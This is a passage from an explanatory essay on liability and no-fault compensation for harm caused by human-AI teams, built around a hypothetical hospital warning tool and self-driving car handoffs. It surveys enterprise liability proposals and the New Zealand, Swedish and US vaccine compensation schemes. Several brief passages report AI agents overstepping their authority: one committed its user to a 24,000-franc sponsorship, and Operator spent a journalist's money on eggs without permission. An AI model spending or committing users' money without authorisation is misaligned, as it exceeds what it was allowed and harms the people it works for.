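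*Should Automakers Be Responsible for Accidents?*, an article published by the Cato Institute, argues for a broader rule under which carmakers would pay for car accidents in general, including those in which a person was driving. Much of this cost now falls on medical and disability insurers or on taxpayers, who can't redesign a car. The article also considers using insurance premiums to improve people's driving. The rule would cover handoffs because it would apply whether the driver or the car had control.

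### Logue's three conditions

Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, proposes making manufacturers and deployers pay for all physical injuries arising from the use of AI, including medical AI. The case for this depends on three conditions, which Logue would apply to any product or service that causes physical harm.

The business must be the cheapest *deterrable* cost avoider, meaning the one that can avoid the harm at the lowest cost among those who would change their behaviour if they had to pay for it. The ward's nurses could save the 40 patients by checking more closely, but the threat of damages probably wouldn't keep them alert for long, just as training and instructions don't. The hospital and the developer can respond to that threat by reorganising the work or improving the tool.

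Consumers must also be hard to deter. People misjudge risks, and their health and disability insurers don't charge them more for using risky AI products, which Logue calls the first-party insurance externality. A patient on the ward pays the same premium whether the hospital's warning tool is good or bad, so he has no financial reason to look for a better one, and he can't choose one if he arrives by ambulance.

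Finally, the remaining risk must be insurable and idiosyncratic, meaning that it strikes people separately. The ward's risk looks insurable because the number of deaths is predictable enough for an insurer to set a price. If 20,000 patients pass through each year, 50 die on average, and the number varies only by chance, it would fall between about 36 and 64 in 19 years out of 20. For ten such wards together, the total would usually stay within about 9% of 500.

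Financial advice fails this last condition. Suppose 10,000 people each invest $100,000 on an AI adviser's recommendation and the market falls by 20%. They lose $200 million at once, and insuring more of them would only increase the insurer's loss. Logue would therefore leave financial AI to other rules. An adviser would owe a heightened duty of care and duties of loyalty, and would be strictly liable for failures of execution, presumably including buying the wrong shares. Strict liability might cover the agent that committed its user to a 24,000-franc sponsorship in Davos, but an investor who lost money on careful advice would get nothing.

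Medical AI also carries some shared risk, because a bad update could affect every hospital with the same tool at once. Insurance scholars disagree about how much such risks matter. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. Existing policies already cover some AI liability without mentioning it, and cyber insurance also began small before growing into a $16.6 billion business in the United States.

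The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, is less optimistic in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. It points out that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and that insurers never learned to verify their customers' security well enough to make them safer. AI is spreading much faster. The optimistic view seems right for a warning tool with a known miss rate and thousands of similar patients, but an insurer has much less information about a new kind of agent.

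Logue proposes a federal statute modelled on workers' compensation. An agency would decide claims and pay scheduled benefits for financial losses and for suffering, and victims would lose their state tort claims for injuries the statute covers. The ward's families would gain, because they have no good tort claim to give up. Victims of obvious carelessness might do worse. The jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* valued one death and one serious injury at about $129 million, while a fund with Abraham and Rabin's limits would pay at most $1 million for the death.

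### Doctors, hospitals and developers as one enterprise

In *Applying a Common Enterprise Theory of Liability to Clinical AI Systems*, Chan (2022) combines both senses of enterprise liability. Doctors, hospitals and the makers of clinical AI would count as one enterprise and be strictly liable together. Chan worries that because each owes the patient a different legal duty, the patient may struggle to recover from any of them.

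In *Mracek v. Bryn Mawr Hospital* (2009), which Chan discusses, a patient blamed his injuries on a surgical robot that had malfunctioned during his operation. The court refused to let a doctor experienced in robotic surgery testify, because he didn't know enough about how the robot worked, and the manufacturer won without a trial. Under Chan's rule, the patient wouldn't have had to prove which part of the robot had failed or whether his surgeon should have noticed. He would still have had to show that the operation had injured him.

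The table compares how far each proposal reaches.

| | Who pays | What the claim still depends on | A crash after a Level 3 handoff | The deaths on the ward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traynor | Manufacturer | A defect | Only with a defect | Only with a defect |
| Vladeck | Carmaker and suppliers | A fully autonomous car and nobody to blame | Not covered | Not covered |
| Abraham and Rabin | Carmakers, through a fund | A Level 4 or 5 car | Not covered | Not covered |
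| Cato Institute article | Carmakers | A car accident | Covered | Not covered |
| Chan | Doctors, hospitals and developers | Harm from clinical AI | Not covered | Probably covered |
| Logue | Manufacturers and deployers | Physical injury from the use of AI | Probably covered | Probably covered |

### Which deaths arise from the tool?

Chan's and Logue's rules would probably cover the ward, but someone would have to decide which deaths come from using the AI. This is easier for cars because a car injures people by hitting them. Even for cars, Abraham and Rabin would not compensate a cyclist who rode into the back of one that was stopping properly, because the injury wouldn't arise out of the car's operation. With a warning tool, the harm is a failure to save people who are already ill, and a hospital could argue that all of them died of their illnesses.

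Suppose each death is a $1 million loss. If the rule covers every emergency that both the tool and the nurses missed, the ward's 50 deaths cost $50 million. If it covers only deaths due to reliance on the tool, they cost $40 million, because the nurses would have missed ten of the patients even without the tool. Nobody can tell which ten, so the fund would have to pay each of the 50 families $800,000.

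Counting every miss is simpler because the tool's log and the patient's record contain all the necessary information. Counting only deaths due to reliance requires an estimate of how many of the missed patients the nurses would have saved without the tool, and that number falls as the nurses lose skill. A hospital shouldn't owe less because its nurses have lost skill, but if lost skill cut the deaths due to reliance from 40 to 30, its bill would drop by $10 million although the same 50 patients die.

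In the version of the ward with many false alarms, nurses also dismissed 54 correct flags, and those patients died. A rule that paid only when the tool was wrong would leave their families out. It would also encourage the developer to make the tool flag almost everyone to avoid misses. Covering the dismissed flags as well would raise the bill to $104 million, but it would give the developer a reason to reduce false alarms.

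### No credit for the patients saved

The ward's tool saves 90 patients whom the nurses would have missed, but a hospital that pays for every miss receives nothing for saving them. With the tool in use, 50 patients die and the hospital owes $50 million. If it switched the tool off, it would owe nothing, because its nurses take reasonable care, but 100 patients would die.

Enterprise liability still rewards improvements once the tool is in use. Under negligence law, the developer would pay nothing for leaving out the better sensor. Under enterprise liability, it would pay for every miss, so adding the sensor would save it $25 million. Enterprise liability would similarly reward using the proposed list of high-scoring unflagged patients. The next table shows what the ward would pay per 1,000 emergencies under different rules.

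| | Nurses alone | Nurses with the tool | Nurses with the tool and the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 100 | 50 | 26 |
| Negligence, if everyone took reasonable care | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Payment for every miss on wards that use AI | $0 | $50 million | $26 million |
| Payment only for deaths due to reliance | $0 | $40 million | $16 million |
| Payment only for misses above 100 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Payment for every miss on all wards | $100 million | $50 million | $26 million |

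Making hospitals pay for misses only on AI wards discourages the tool but encourages the list. One reply is that the hospital can cover the $50 million by charging each of its 20,000 patients $2,500 more. In return, a patient gets coverage worth $2,500 on average, and his chance of dying because staff missed an emergency falls from one in 200 to one in 400. Regulators value a life at about $10 million, which makes that reduction worth $25,000 to him. A patient who understood this would happily pay the higher price.

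But hospital patients seldom compare prices and death rates, and many hospitals receive a fixed payment for each admission. A hospital that couldn't raise its price would have to find the $50 million elsewhere. Abraham and Rabin doubt that their own system would keep driverless cars off the road, because they expect large profits. Their reasoning is plausible for a carmaker, which can charge for safety and convenience, but less so for a hospital with a fixed budget.

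Another reply is to make the hospital pay only if it does worse than some baseline. If the baseline is what nurses achieve alone, the hospital has no reason to avoid the tool, but the families get nothing. Geistfeld once proposed something similar for driverless cars. A car's design would not count as defective if testing showed that the car was at least twice as safe as an ordinary one and its maker warned buyers about the remaining risk. The team on the ward misses exactly half as many emergencies as nurses alone, so it would just meet that safety threshold.

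Abraham and Rabin object that product law doesn't compare a design with the one it made obsolete. A chainsaw guard can be defective even if it makes the saw twice as safe as one with no guard. They also expect driverless cars to pass Geistfeld's test easily, and the test would then no longer give manufacturers a reason to improve.

A stricter baseline would compare the ward with the best practical team. If that team misses 26 patients, the ward without the list would pay for 24 of its 50 misses, or $480,000 to each of the 50 families. But somebody would have to work out what the best practical team could achieve, which is much like deciding whether a reasonable alternative design existed. A wrong answer would affect every hospital at once.

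Making hospitals pay for missed emergencies on every ward, with or without AI, solves the problem more directly. The hospital would owe $100 million without the tool and $50 million with it, so the lives saved would fully count toward reducing its liability. But this would change the law for all hospital care, including wards that have never used AI. Some countries already run national schemes that compensate medical injuries regardless of fault. A cheaper option is a fixed grant to hospitals that adopt a tool with proven benefits. If the grant didn't depend on the number of deaths, hospitals would still have the same reason to reduce them.

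### Should the hospital or the developer pay?

If only the developer paid, the hospital could save on staff by moving nurses from checking unflagged patients to other work. Deaths would rise from 50 to 100, and the developer's bill from $50 million to $100 million. If only the hospital paid, it would be willing to pay the developer up to $25 million for the better sensor, but it may not know that such a sensor is possible.

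Another reason to involve hospitals, according to Price and Cohen's *Locating Liability for Medical AI* (2023), is that medical AI performs very differently from place to place. A tool developed at a large teaching hospital may do badly at a small rural one. Each hospital can monitor the tool on its own wards, which would be hard for the developer to do everywhere.

Joint liability, as Chan proposes, protects the families if the hospital or the developer goes bankrupt, but it doesn't determine how the two should divide the cost. If they split it equally, the better sensor would save them $25 million in total but save the developer only $12.5 million, so a developer acting alone wouldn't spend $15 million on it. The hospital could contribute, but the two would have to negotiate and trust each other's figures.

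Abraham and Rabin would let carmakers and their suppliers divide the cost by contract. Only the carmaker would pay into their fund, but it could require a tyre supplier to cover its share or accept a lower price for its tyres. They think finding out which company's part caused a crash matters less than Vladeck suggests, because the companies can estimate the risks in advance.

This works well when both sides have similar bargaining power. A small hospital that buys software from one of the largest AI companies may have to accept whatever contract it is offered, including one that passes the whole bill back to the hospital. A legislature could prevent this by fixing a minimum share for each side. The division would be somewhat arbitrary, but both sides would have a reason to look for improvements.

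### Would users become careless?

If someone else always pays, a nurse or driver might take less care. On the ward this is a fairly small problem. The hospital already pays when its nurses are negligent, and the nurses have other reasons to be careful, including their jobs, licences and concern for patients. The patients can do almost nothing to protect themselves, so compensating them won't make them careless.

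Drivers have more control. Abraham and Rabin would not compensate owners for injuries caused by their own negligence, such as failing to install a software update, but the fund would have to prove that negligence. This exception would rarely matter in a car that always drives itself, but it could come up in nearly every claim involving a handoff. The fund would argue that the driver had reacted too slowly, and she would again have to defend her few seconds of confusion.

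A more limited exception would exclude only gross misconduct, such as driving drunk. The fund would then pay for harm from an ordinary slow takeover, whether or not a better driver would have taken over in time. This would probably cause few extra crashes, since drivers don't want to get hurt. Abraham and Rabin also point out that the threat of liability already gives drivers little reason to take care, because an insurer pays and the driver's premium rises only later.

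### Paying twice for insurance

In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026), Geistfeld objects that strict enterprise liability could leave the people it protects worse off, because most people already have some insurance. Suppose a car crash leaves a woman with a $100,000 hospital bill, which her health insurance covers. Under enterprise liability, the price of her car would also include the carmaker's insurance for the same bill, so she would pay for two policies to cover one loss.

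Health insurers pay for many injuries without charging higher premiums to people who use risky products. Logue thinks this leaves nobody with enough reason to make the products safer. Geistfeld accepts the same fact but thinks that making the manufacturer pay as well would add cost without necessarily adding enough safety to justify it.

Letting the health insurer reclaim its money from the carmaker would reduce the duplication. In a competitive market, health premiums should then fall by roughly as much as the car's price rises, but reclaiming the money has its own costs. Alternatively, the fund could pay only for losses that other insurance leaves uncovered. This would be cheaper, but the carmaker would no longer bear the full cost of the injuries and so would have less reason to prevent them.

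The cost also depends on how victims make their claims. Abraham and Rabin cite RAND Corporation research which found that legal fees took 45 cents of every dollar spent on car-accident lawsuits. A true no-fault system would spend about seven cents. At those rates, paying $2,500 in benefits to each patient on the ward would cost about $4,500 per patient through lawsuits and $2,700 through a fund. Geistfeld's objection is therefore much stronger against Vladeck's proposal for strict liability in the courts than against an administrative system like Logue's.

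Some invented figures show when the objection succeeds. Suppose that $1,000 of the $2,500 in benefits duplicates insurance patients already have. Each patient then pays $2,700 for $1,500 of new coverage, a loss of $1,200. If paying for every miss led the developer to add the better sensor, 25 more patients in every 20,000 would survive. At $10 million a life, that is worth $12,500 to each patient, before the cost of the sensor. Patients would therefore come out ahead if enterprise liability had more than about a one in ten chance of bringing about such an improvement when negligence law would not. If nobody knows how to improve the tool, patients would lose the $1,200 without becoming any safer.

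## Could a compensation scheme pay victims without finding fault?

A compensation fund can pay the ward's families without holding anyone liable. Under enterprise liability, a victim has to identify the business whose activity harmed her, and that business pays. A fund collects money in advance from a large group and pays anyone whose injury qualifies under its rules. Logue's proposed statute and workers' compensation fall in between, because they pay fixed benefits without a lawsuit but charge the businesses that create the risk.

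New Zealand, Sweden and the United States have run funds for decades, though the American one described here covers only vaccines.

| | Who pays in | Who decides claims | Can the victim sue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise liability in the courts | The business that created the risk | A judge or jury | Yes, that is how she claims |
| New Zealand | Workers, employers, vehicle owners and taxpayers | A public corporation | Not for compensation for a covered injury |
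| Sweden | The 21 regions that fund healthcare | The regions' own insurer | Yes |
| US vaccine programme | Vaccine makers, through a tax on each dose | Officials of a federal court | Only after claiming from the programme |

New Zealand's Court of Appeal, in *Accident Compensation Corporation v D* (2025), describes the country's scheme as a "social contract" in which injured people give up the right to sue in return for certainty about what they will receive. As with Logue's statute, victims of obvious carelessness would give up much more than the ward's families, who would give up very little.

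### New Zealand's test for treatment injuries

New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC) covers injuries at home, at work and on the road, and injuries caused by medical treatment. According to ACC's *Your Official Information Act request* (2025), it decided 23,838 treatment-injury claims in the year to June 2025 and accepted 74.5% of them. It paid NZ$411.5 million that year on new and older claims. Complicated claims, which include treatment injuries, take an average of 39 days to decide, according to ACC's *Injury claim statistics*.

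Under the *Accident Compensation Act 2001*, a treatment injury must meet these conditions:

- The person suffered it while seeking or receiving treatment from a registered health professional.
- The treatment caused it.
- It was not "a necessary part, or ordinary consequence" of the treatment, given the patient's health and the clinical knowledge of the time.

The Act excludes injuries that result wholly or substantially from the patient's underlying condition, or solely from a decision about how to allocate resources. It defines treatment broadly to include diagnosis, failure to treat in time, tool failure, and support systems such as a hospital's policies and practices.

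The ward's patients may not qualify, even though nobody treated them in time, because ACC's *Treatment Injury External Clinical Advice Guide* (2020) tells medical advisers that a failure to treat requires a departure from a standard. Another treatment "could and should" have been given, based on the clinical signs at the time. In *Accident Compensation Corporation v Adlam* (2016), a case about whether doctors should have performed an emergency caesarean earlier, the High Court held that there is no treatment injury if only hindsight shows that a different course would have gone better. The case then went to the Court of Appeal as *Adlam v Accident Compensation Corporation* (2017).

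Fault therefore partly matters again when patients complain about something staff did not do. A patient hurt by a careful surgeon's operation can get cover, but a patient harmed because a careful nurse didn't examine them closely may not. ACC's decisions fit this pattern. Between mid-2020 and October 2025, it accepted 1,103 claims about omitted or mistaken treatment and declined 1,268, according to RNZ's *ACC paid out $92m to people who didn't receive medical treatment on time* (2025). It therefore accepted 47% of these claims, compared with about 73% of all treatment injury claims over nearly the same period. The largest group of successful claimants was 444 people with a late or missed diagnosis, who received NZ$46 million.

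The families could try other parts of the definition. One covers the failure of a tool, but ACC could deny that this tool had failed, because it worked as specified. The part on support systems looks more promising, because checking unflagged patients less closely had become one of the ward's practices. But ACC might reply that the patients died of their illnesses, or that the hospital had merely allocated its nurses' time.

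A recent case offers a better argument. RNZ's *ACC appealing court decision ordering it to fund care of baby* (2025) describes a pregnant woman whose screening test put the chance of Down syndrome at about one in 13,000. Her midwife told her she didn't need more tests, and the baby was born with the condition. The mother did not allege that anyone had done the test incorrectly. A District Court judge still granted cover, because the result was a false negative and the mother had relied on it when she decided to continue the pregnancy. Her lawyer called this "a separate branch of treatment injury where fault is not required".

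The warning tool's silence is also a false negative, and the nurses relied on it. If the judge's reasoning holds, the ward's families have a plausible claim. But ACC obtained leave to appeal to the High Court, arguing that cover requires somebody to have fallen below a professional standard. The families could cite an earlier case about a missed diagnosis of spina bifida, in which the Court of Appeal thought it appropriate to err on the side of cover in marginal cases, according to Thomson Reuters' *ACC's appeal against cover for spina bifida fails*.

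The families would still have to prove causation. Speight (2024), in *Treatment injury*, explains that under New Zealand's ACC scheme the treatment must more likely than not have caused the injury, and that the scheme does not cover the loss of a chance of recovery. All 50 families could meet that test on the original ward, but none could if the nurses had relaxed only a little, so the scheme has the same all-or-nothing problem as negligence law.

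### Sweden's test of avoidable injury

In Sweden, patients can claim compensation if an experienced specialist's care would have avoided the injury. The 21 regions that fund most Swedish healthcare own the main insurer, Löf. In 2025, Löf received 22,800 claims, compensated patients in just over 40% of the cases it decided, and paid out just under SEK 740 million, roughly $78 million (Löf, 2026). Claims for late or missed diagnoses are common.

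This test can cover harm without negligence, because an experienced specialist may catch something that a reasonable nurse would miss. On the ward, the result depends on the conditions in which the imagined specialist works. A specialist who examined every unflagged patient carefully would have saved at least the 40 whom the nurses used to catch. Each of the 50 families could show an 80% chance that its relative was among those 40, so all 50 might qualify. But a specialist who had worked beside the tool for months, with a full list of patients, might have become less careful too, since complacency affects experts as well as novices. If Löf used that comparison, it might call many of the deaths unavoidable.

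The first reading fits the purpose of the scheme better. If assessors lower the standard whenever a tool makes everyone less attentive, patients lose their protection just when they need it. The first reading also wouldn't discourage hospitals from adopting the tool, because the scheme covers avoidable deaths on every ward, with or without AI.

### The American vaccine programme

HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026) describes two ways to qualify for compensation under the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program. A claimant can show that a covered vaccine more likely than not caused or significantly aggravated her injury. Or she can show that her injury is listed in the official Vaccine Injury Table and meets the table's requirements. In the second case, the law presumes that the vaccine was responsible unless the government proves that something else more likely than not was.

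Between 1988 and August 2026, people filed about 30,000 petitions. Of the 26,670 the court had decided, almost half led to compensation, though the share has been much higher in recent years. A decision usually takes two to three years. In the 2025 fiscal year, claimants received $143 million and lawyers received $64 million, which was 31% of all spending. The programme pays lawyers even for many unsuccessful petitions. Lawyers still take a smaller share than in car-accident lawsuits, but the programme costs much more to run than the seven cents in the dollar estimated for a true no-fault system. According to its 2024 annual report, Löf handles about 22,000 claims a year with just over 200 employees, though the two schemes aren't directly comparable.

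No ward patient could use the vaccine programme, but a legislature could copy its table for medical AI.

### Sie's proposal for medical AI

In *Medical AI, Civil Recourse Theory, and No-Fault Compensation*, Sie proposes a fund modelled on the vaccine programme. Sie starts from civil recourse theory, the view that tort law exists to let victims of legal wrongs hold the wrongdoers to account. A legal wrong requires a breach of a duty owed to the victim, so a patient who can't show a breach has no claim in tort, however badly she is hurt. Sie thinks strict enterprise liability stretches tort law beyond its principles by turning it into a tool for deterrence and compensation. A fund would pay the patient without changing tort law, and developers and hospitals would have less reason to fear liability.

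This describes the ward well. The nurse, the hospital and the developer wronged nobody, and a judgment against any of them would imply that they had. But the argument addresses which legal institution should pay, not who should bear the cost. A legislature could collect the fund's money from the hospitals and developers whose tools are involved in deaths, which would give them much the same incentives as enterprise liability. Many lawyers would also reject the premise, because American courts have imposed strict liability for defective products since the 1960s.

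Vaccines are also an easier case than warning tools. People usually receive a vaccine while healthy, on a recorded date, and doctors can look for a known reaction within a known period. The ward's patients were already ill, and they died because nobody intervened. A table for medical AI could list "death from an emergency that the tool did not flag" and create a presumption that reliance on the tool caused the death. On the original ward, the fund could not rebut that presumption. If the nurses had still caught 85 of the 100 unflagged emergencies, the fund could show that two in three of the patients who died would have died anyway, and might then pay nobody. The presumption would help families most if no one had measured how much the nurses relied on the tool.

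A badly designed fund can reject almost every claim. A separate American programme covers injuries from vaccines and drugs used in emergencies such as pandemics. By June 2026 its officials had decided 8,004 claims and found 149 eligible, less than 2%, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026).

### A fund for harm by AI agents

In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Haykel (2025) considers three responses to harm by AI agents: ordinary liability, immunity for developers who accept audits or disclose more, and no-fault compensation funds. A fund would only need to verify that harm had occurred and fell into a covered category, so victims would not have to work out which of several companies was responsible.

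A fund that ignores fault still needs a clear definition of harm. Haykel suggests starting with a pilot for financial agents that covers unauthorised transactions above a minimum amount. In one of his examples, OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs without permission in 2025, a purchase that would probably fall below the minimum. The 24,000-franc sponsorship in Davos might qualify, but the fund would have to decide whether asking an agent to arrange meetings had authorised it to spend money.

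Haykel says agents do so many different things that nobody has enough data to set contributions, so he recommends a federal system for reporting incidents. He also notes that the safest developers may leave if joining is voluntary. Suppose two developers cause $1 million and $9 million of harm a year and each pays $5 million. The safer one would save $4 million by leaving and covering its own harm, and the other's bill would rise to $9 million. Compulsory membership would keep the safer developer in, and charging each developer for the harm its own agents cause would remove the safer one's reason to leave.

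He also considers hybrids, such as a fund that pays victims at once and then recovers the money from a responsible company, as the US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund does. That would suit human-AI teams well, because the victim would get paid while the hospital and developer argued about fault. Another hybrid keeps the right to sue for severe injuries, as American no-fault car insurance does. It would help the ward's families less, since they can't prove negligence however severe the harm.

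### Would people take less care?

Negligence law doesn't deter interaction harms, because nobody has to pay for them, so a compensation fund wouldn't weaken deterrence in those cases. But a fund could also protect careless people. In New Zealand, workers' levies and taxes pay for treatment injuries, so a hospital doesn't pay more when its patients die from them.

The evidence from these countries is thin. ACC decided more than six times as many treatment-injury claims in 2024/25 as in 2005/06, but it cautions that claims don't measure how often injuries happen. In Sweden, claims per visit or hospital stay rose by 46% between 2015 and 2025, but Löf reports that avoidable injuries are falling, especially in areas with long-running safety programmes, such as childbirth and joint replacement. Löf helps to run such programmes, so it is partly judging its own work. Its figures suggest that care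 can get safer without the threat of lawsuits, but they don't show whether lawsuits would have made it even safer.

Contributions based on each hospital's record, known as experience rating, could restore much of the incentive. Suppose 100 hospitals like the one in the ward example share the cost equally, and each death costs the fund $1 million. A hospital that spent $15 million on the better sensor would prevent 25 deaths and save the fund $25 million, but its own contribution would fall by only $250,000. With full experience rating, its contribution would fall by the full $25 million.

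Experience rating works less well for small hospitals. A hospital that expects five such deaths a year could easily have two or eight by chance, and would pay more after an unlucky year. The fund could average each small hospital's record over several years. It could also charge developers according to their records, which chance affects less because a developer's tool runs on many wards.

### Smaller payments and arguments about cause

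Funds usually pay less than a successful lawsuit. In one New Zealand case, a man developed a spinal condition after taking an acne drug. ACC paid him 80% of his lost income for two years, until he turned 65. He started court proceedings less than three weeks before the payments ended. In Sweden, Löf's average payment for an orthopaedic injury in 2025 was SEK 39,250, or roughly $4,000. Swedish patients also have public healthcare and sick pay, which leave fewer losses to cover.

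A scheme based mainly on lost income would pay little for the death of a retired patient, and many of the ward's patients are probably old. A fixed payment for each death would treat the families more equally. Even a modest payment would be better for them than a negligence claim they are almost certain to lose.

Removing fault also leaves room for many disputes. Neal (2025) reports in *Teen left paralysed by Guillain-Barré syndrome denied ACC cover on appeal* that a New Zealand boy's mother phoned a medical helpline and got the wrong advice. ACC accepted that the resulting seven-to-eight-hour delay was a failure to treat him promptly. He still lost in three courts because the experts had no evidence that earlier treatment would have improved the outcome. In Denmark, the patient-compensation appeals board made more than 3,500 decisions in 2025, the most since 2020, according to Ankenævnet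 for Patienterstatningen's *Årsberetning 2025*.

In the American vaccine compensation programme, the government often settles without accepting that the vaccine was to blame. Pearlman (2025), in *Report from the Department of Justice*, counts 1,452 compensated cases between June 2024 and November 2025, including 860 that the government had not conceded.

A fund for human-AI teams could avoid much of this by paying for every emergency that the tool did not flag and staff missed, or by paying every family the same share of a full award.

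### Who would find out what went wrong?

Lawsuits can force a hospital or developer to disclose its records and answer questions in public. A compensation fund may pay a family quickly without anyone investigating why the patient died. New Zealand assigns compensation and patient safety to separate bodies. The Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC) makes no findings about professional conduct, but it must notify the authority responsible for patient safety if it believes the public is at risk.

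Patients can also complain to the Health and Disability Commissioner (HDC), and some cases go to a tribunal. HDC's *Director of Proceedings v Health New Zealand* (2025) concerns a hospital patient with a dangerously high early-warning score, which is calculated from vital signs. Staff missed chances to call intensive care and were confused about who should make the emergency call. Health New Zealand accepted that it had breached the patient's right to reasonable care, so there was a public finding of fault despite the no-fault scheme.

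That process still depends on someone noticing a lapse, and nobody on the ward would. Blame-free investigation is more useful there, because nurses can admit, without risking their jobs, that they have come to rely on the tool. Swedish hospitals must investigate and report serious events that could have been avoided. Region Östergötland made 71 such reports in 2025, most of them about delayed care.

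A fund could keep a record of similar deaths across many wards, which neither courts nor single hospitals have. But families can't claim for a death if they don't know that the tool gave no alert, and ACC acknowledges that not all treatment injuries lead to a claim. So the hospital would have to report every missed emergency to the fund, whether or not the family asked.
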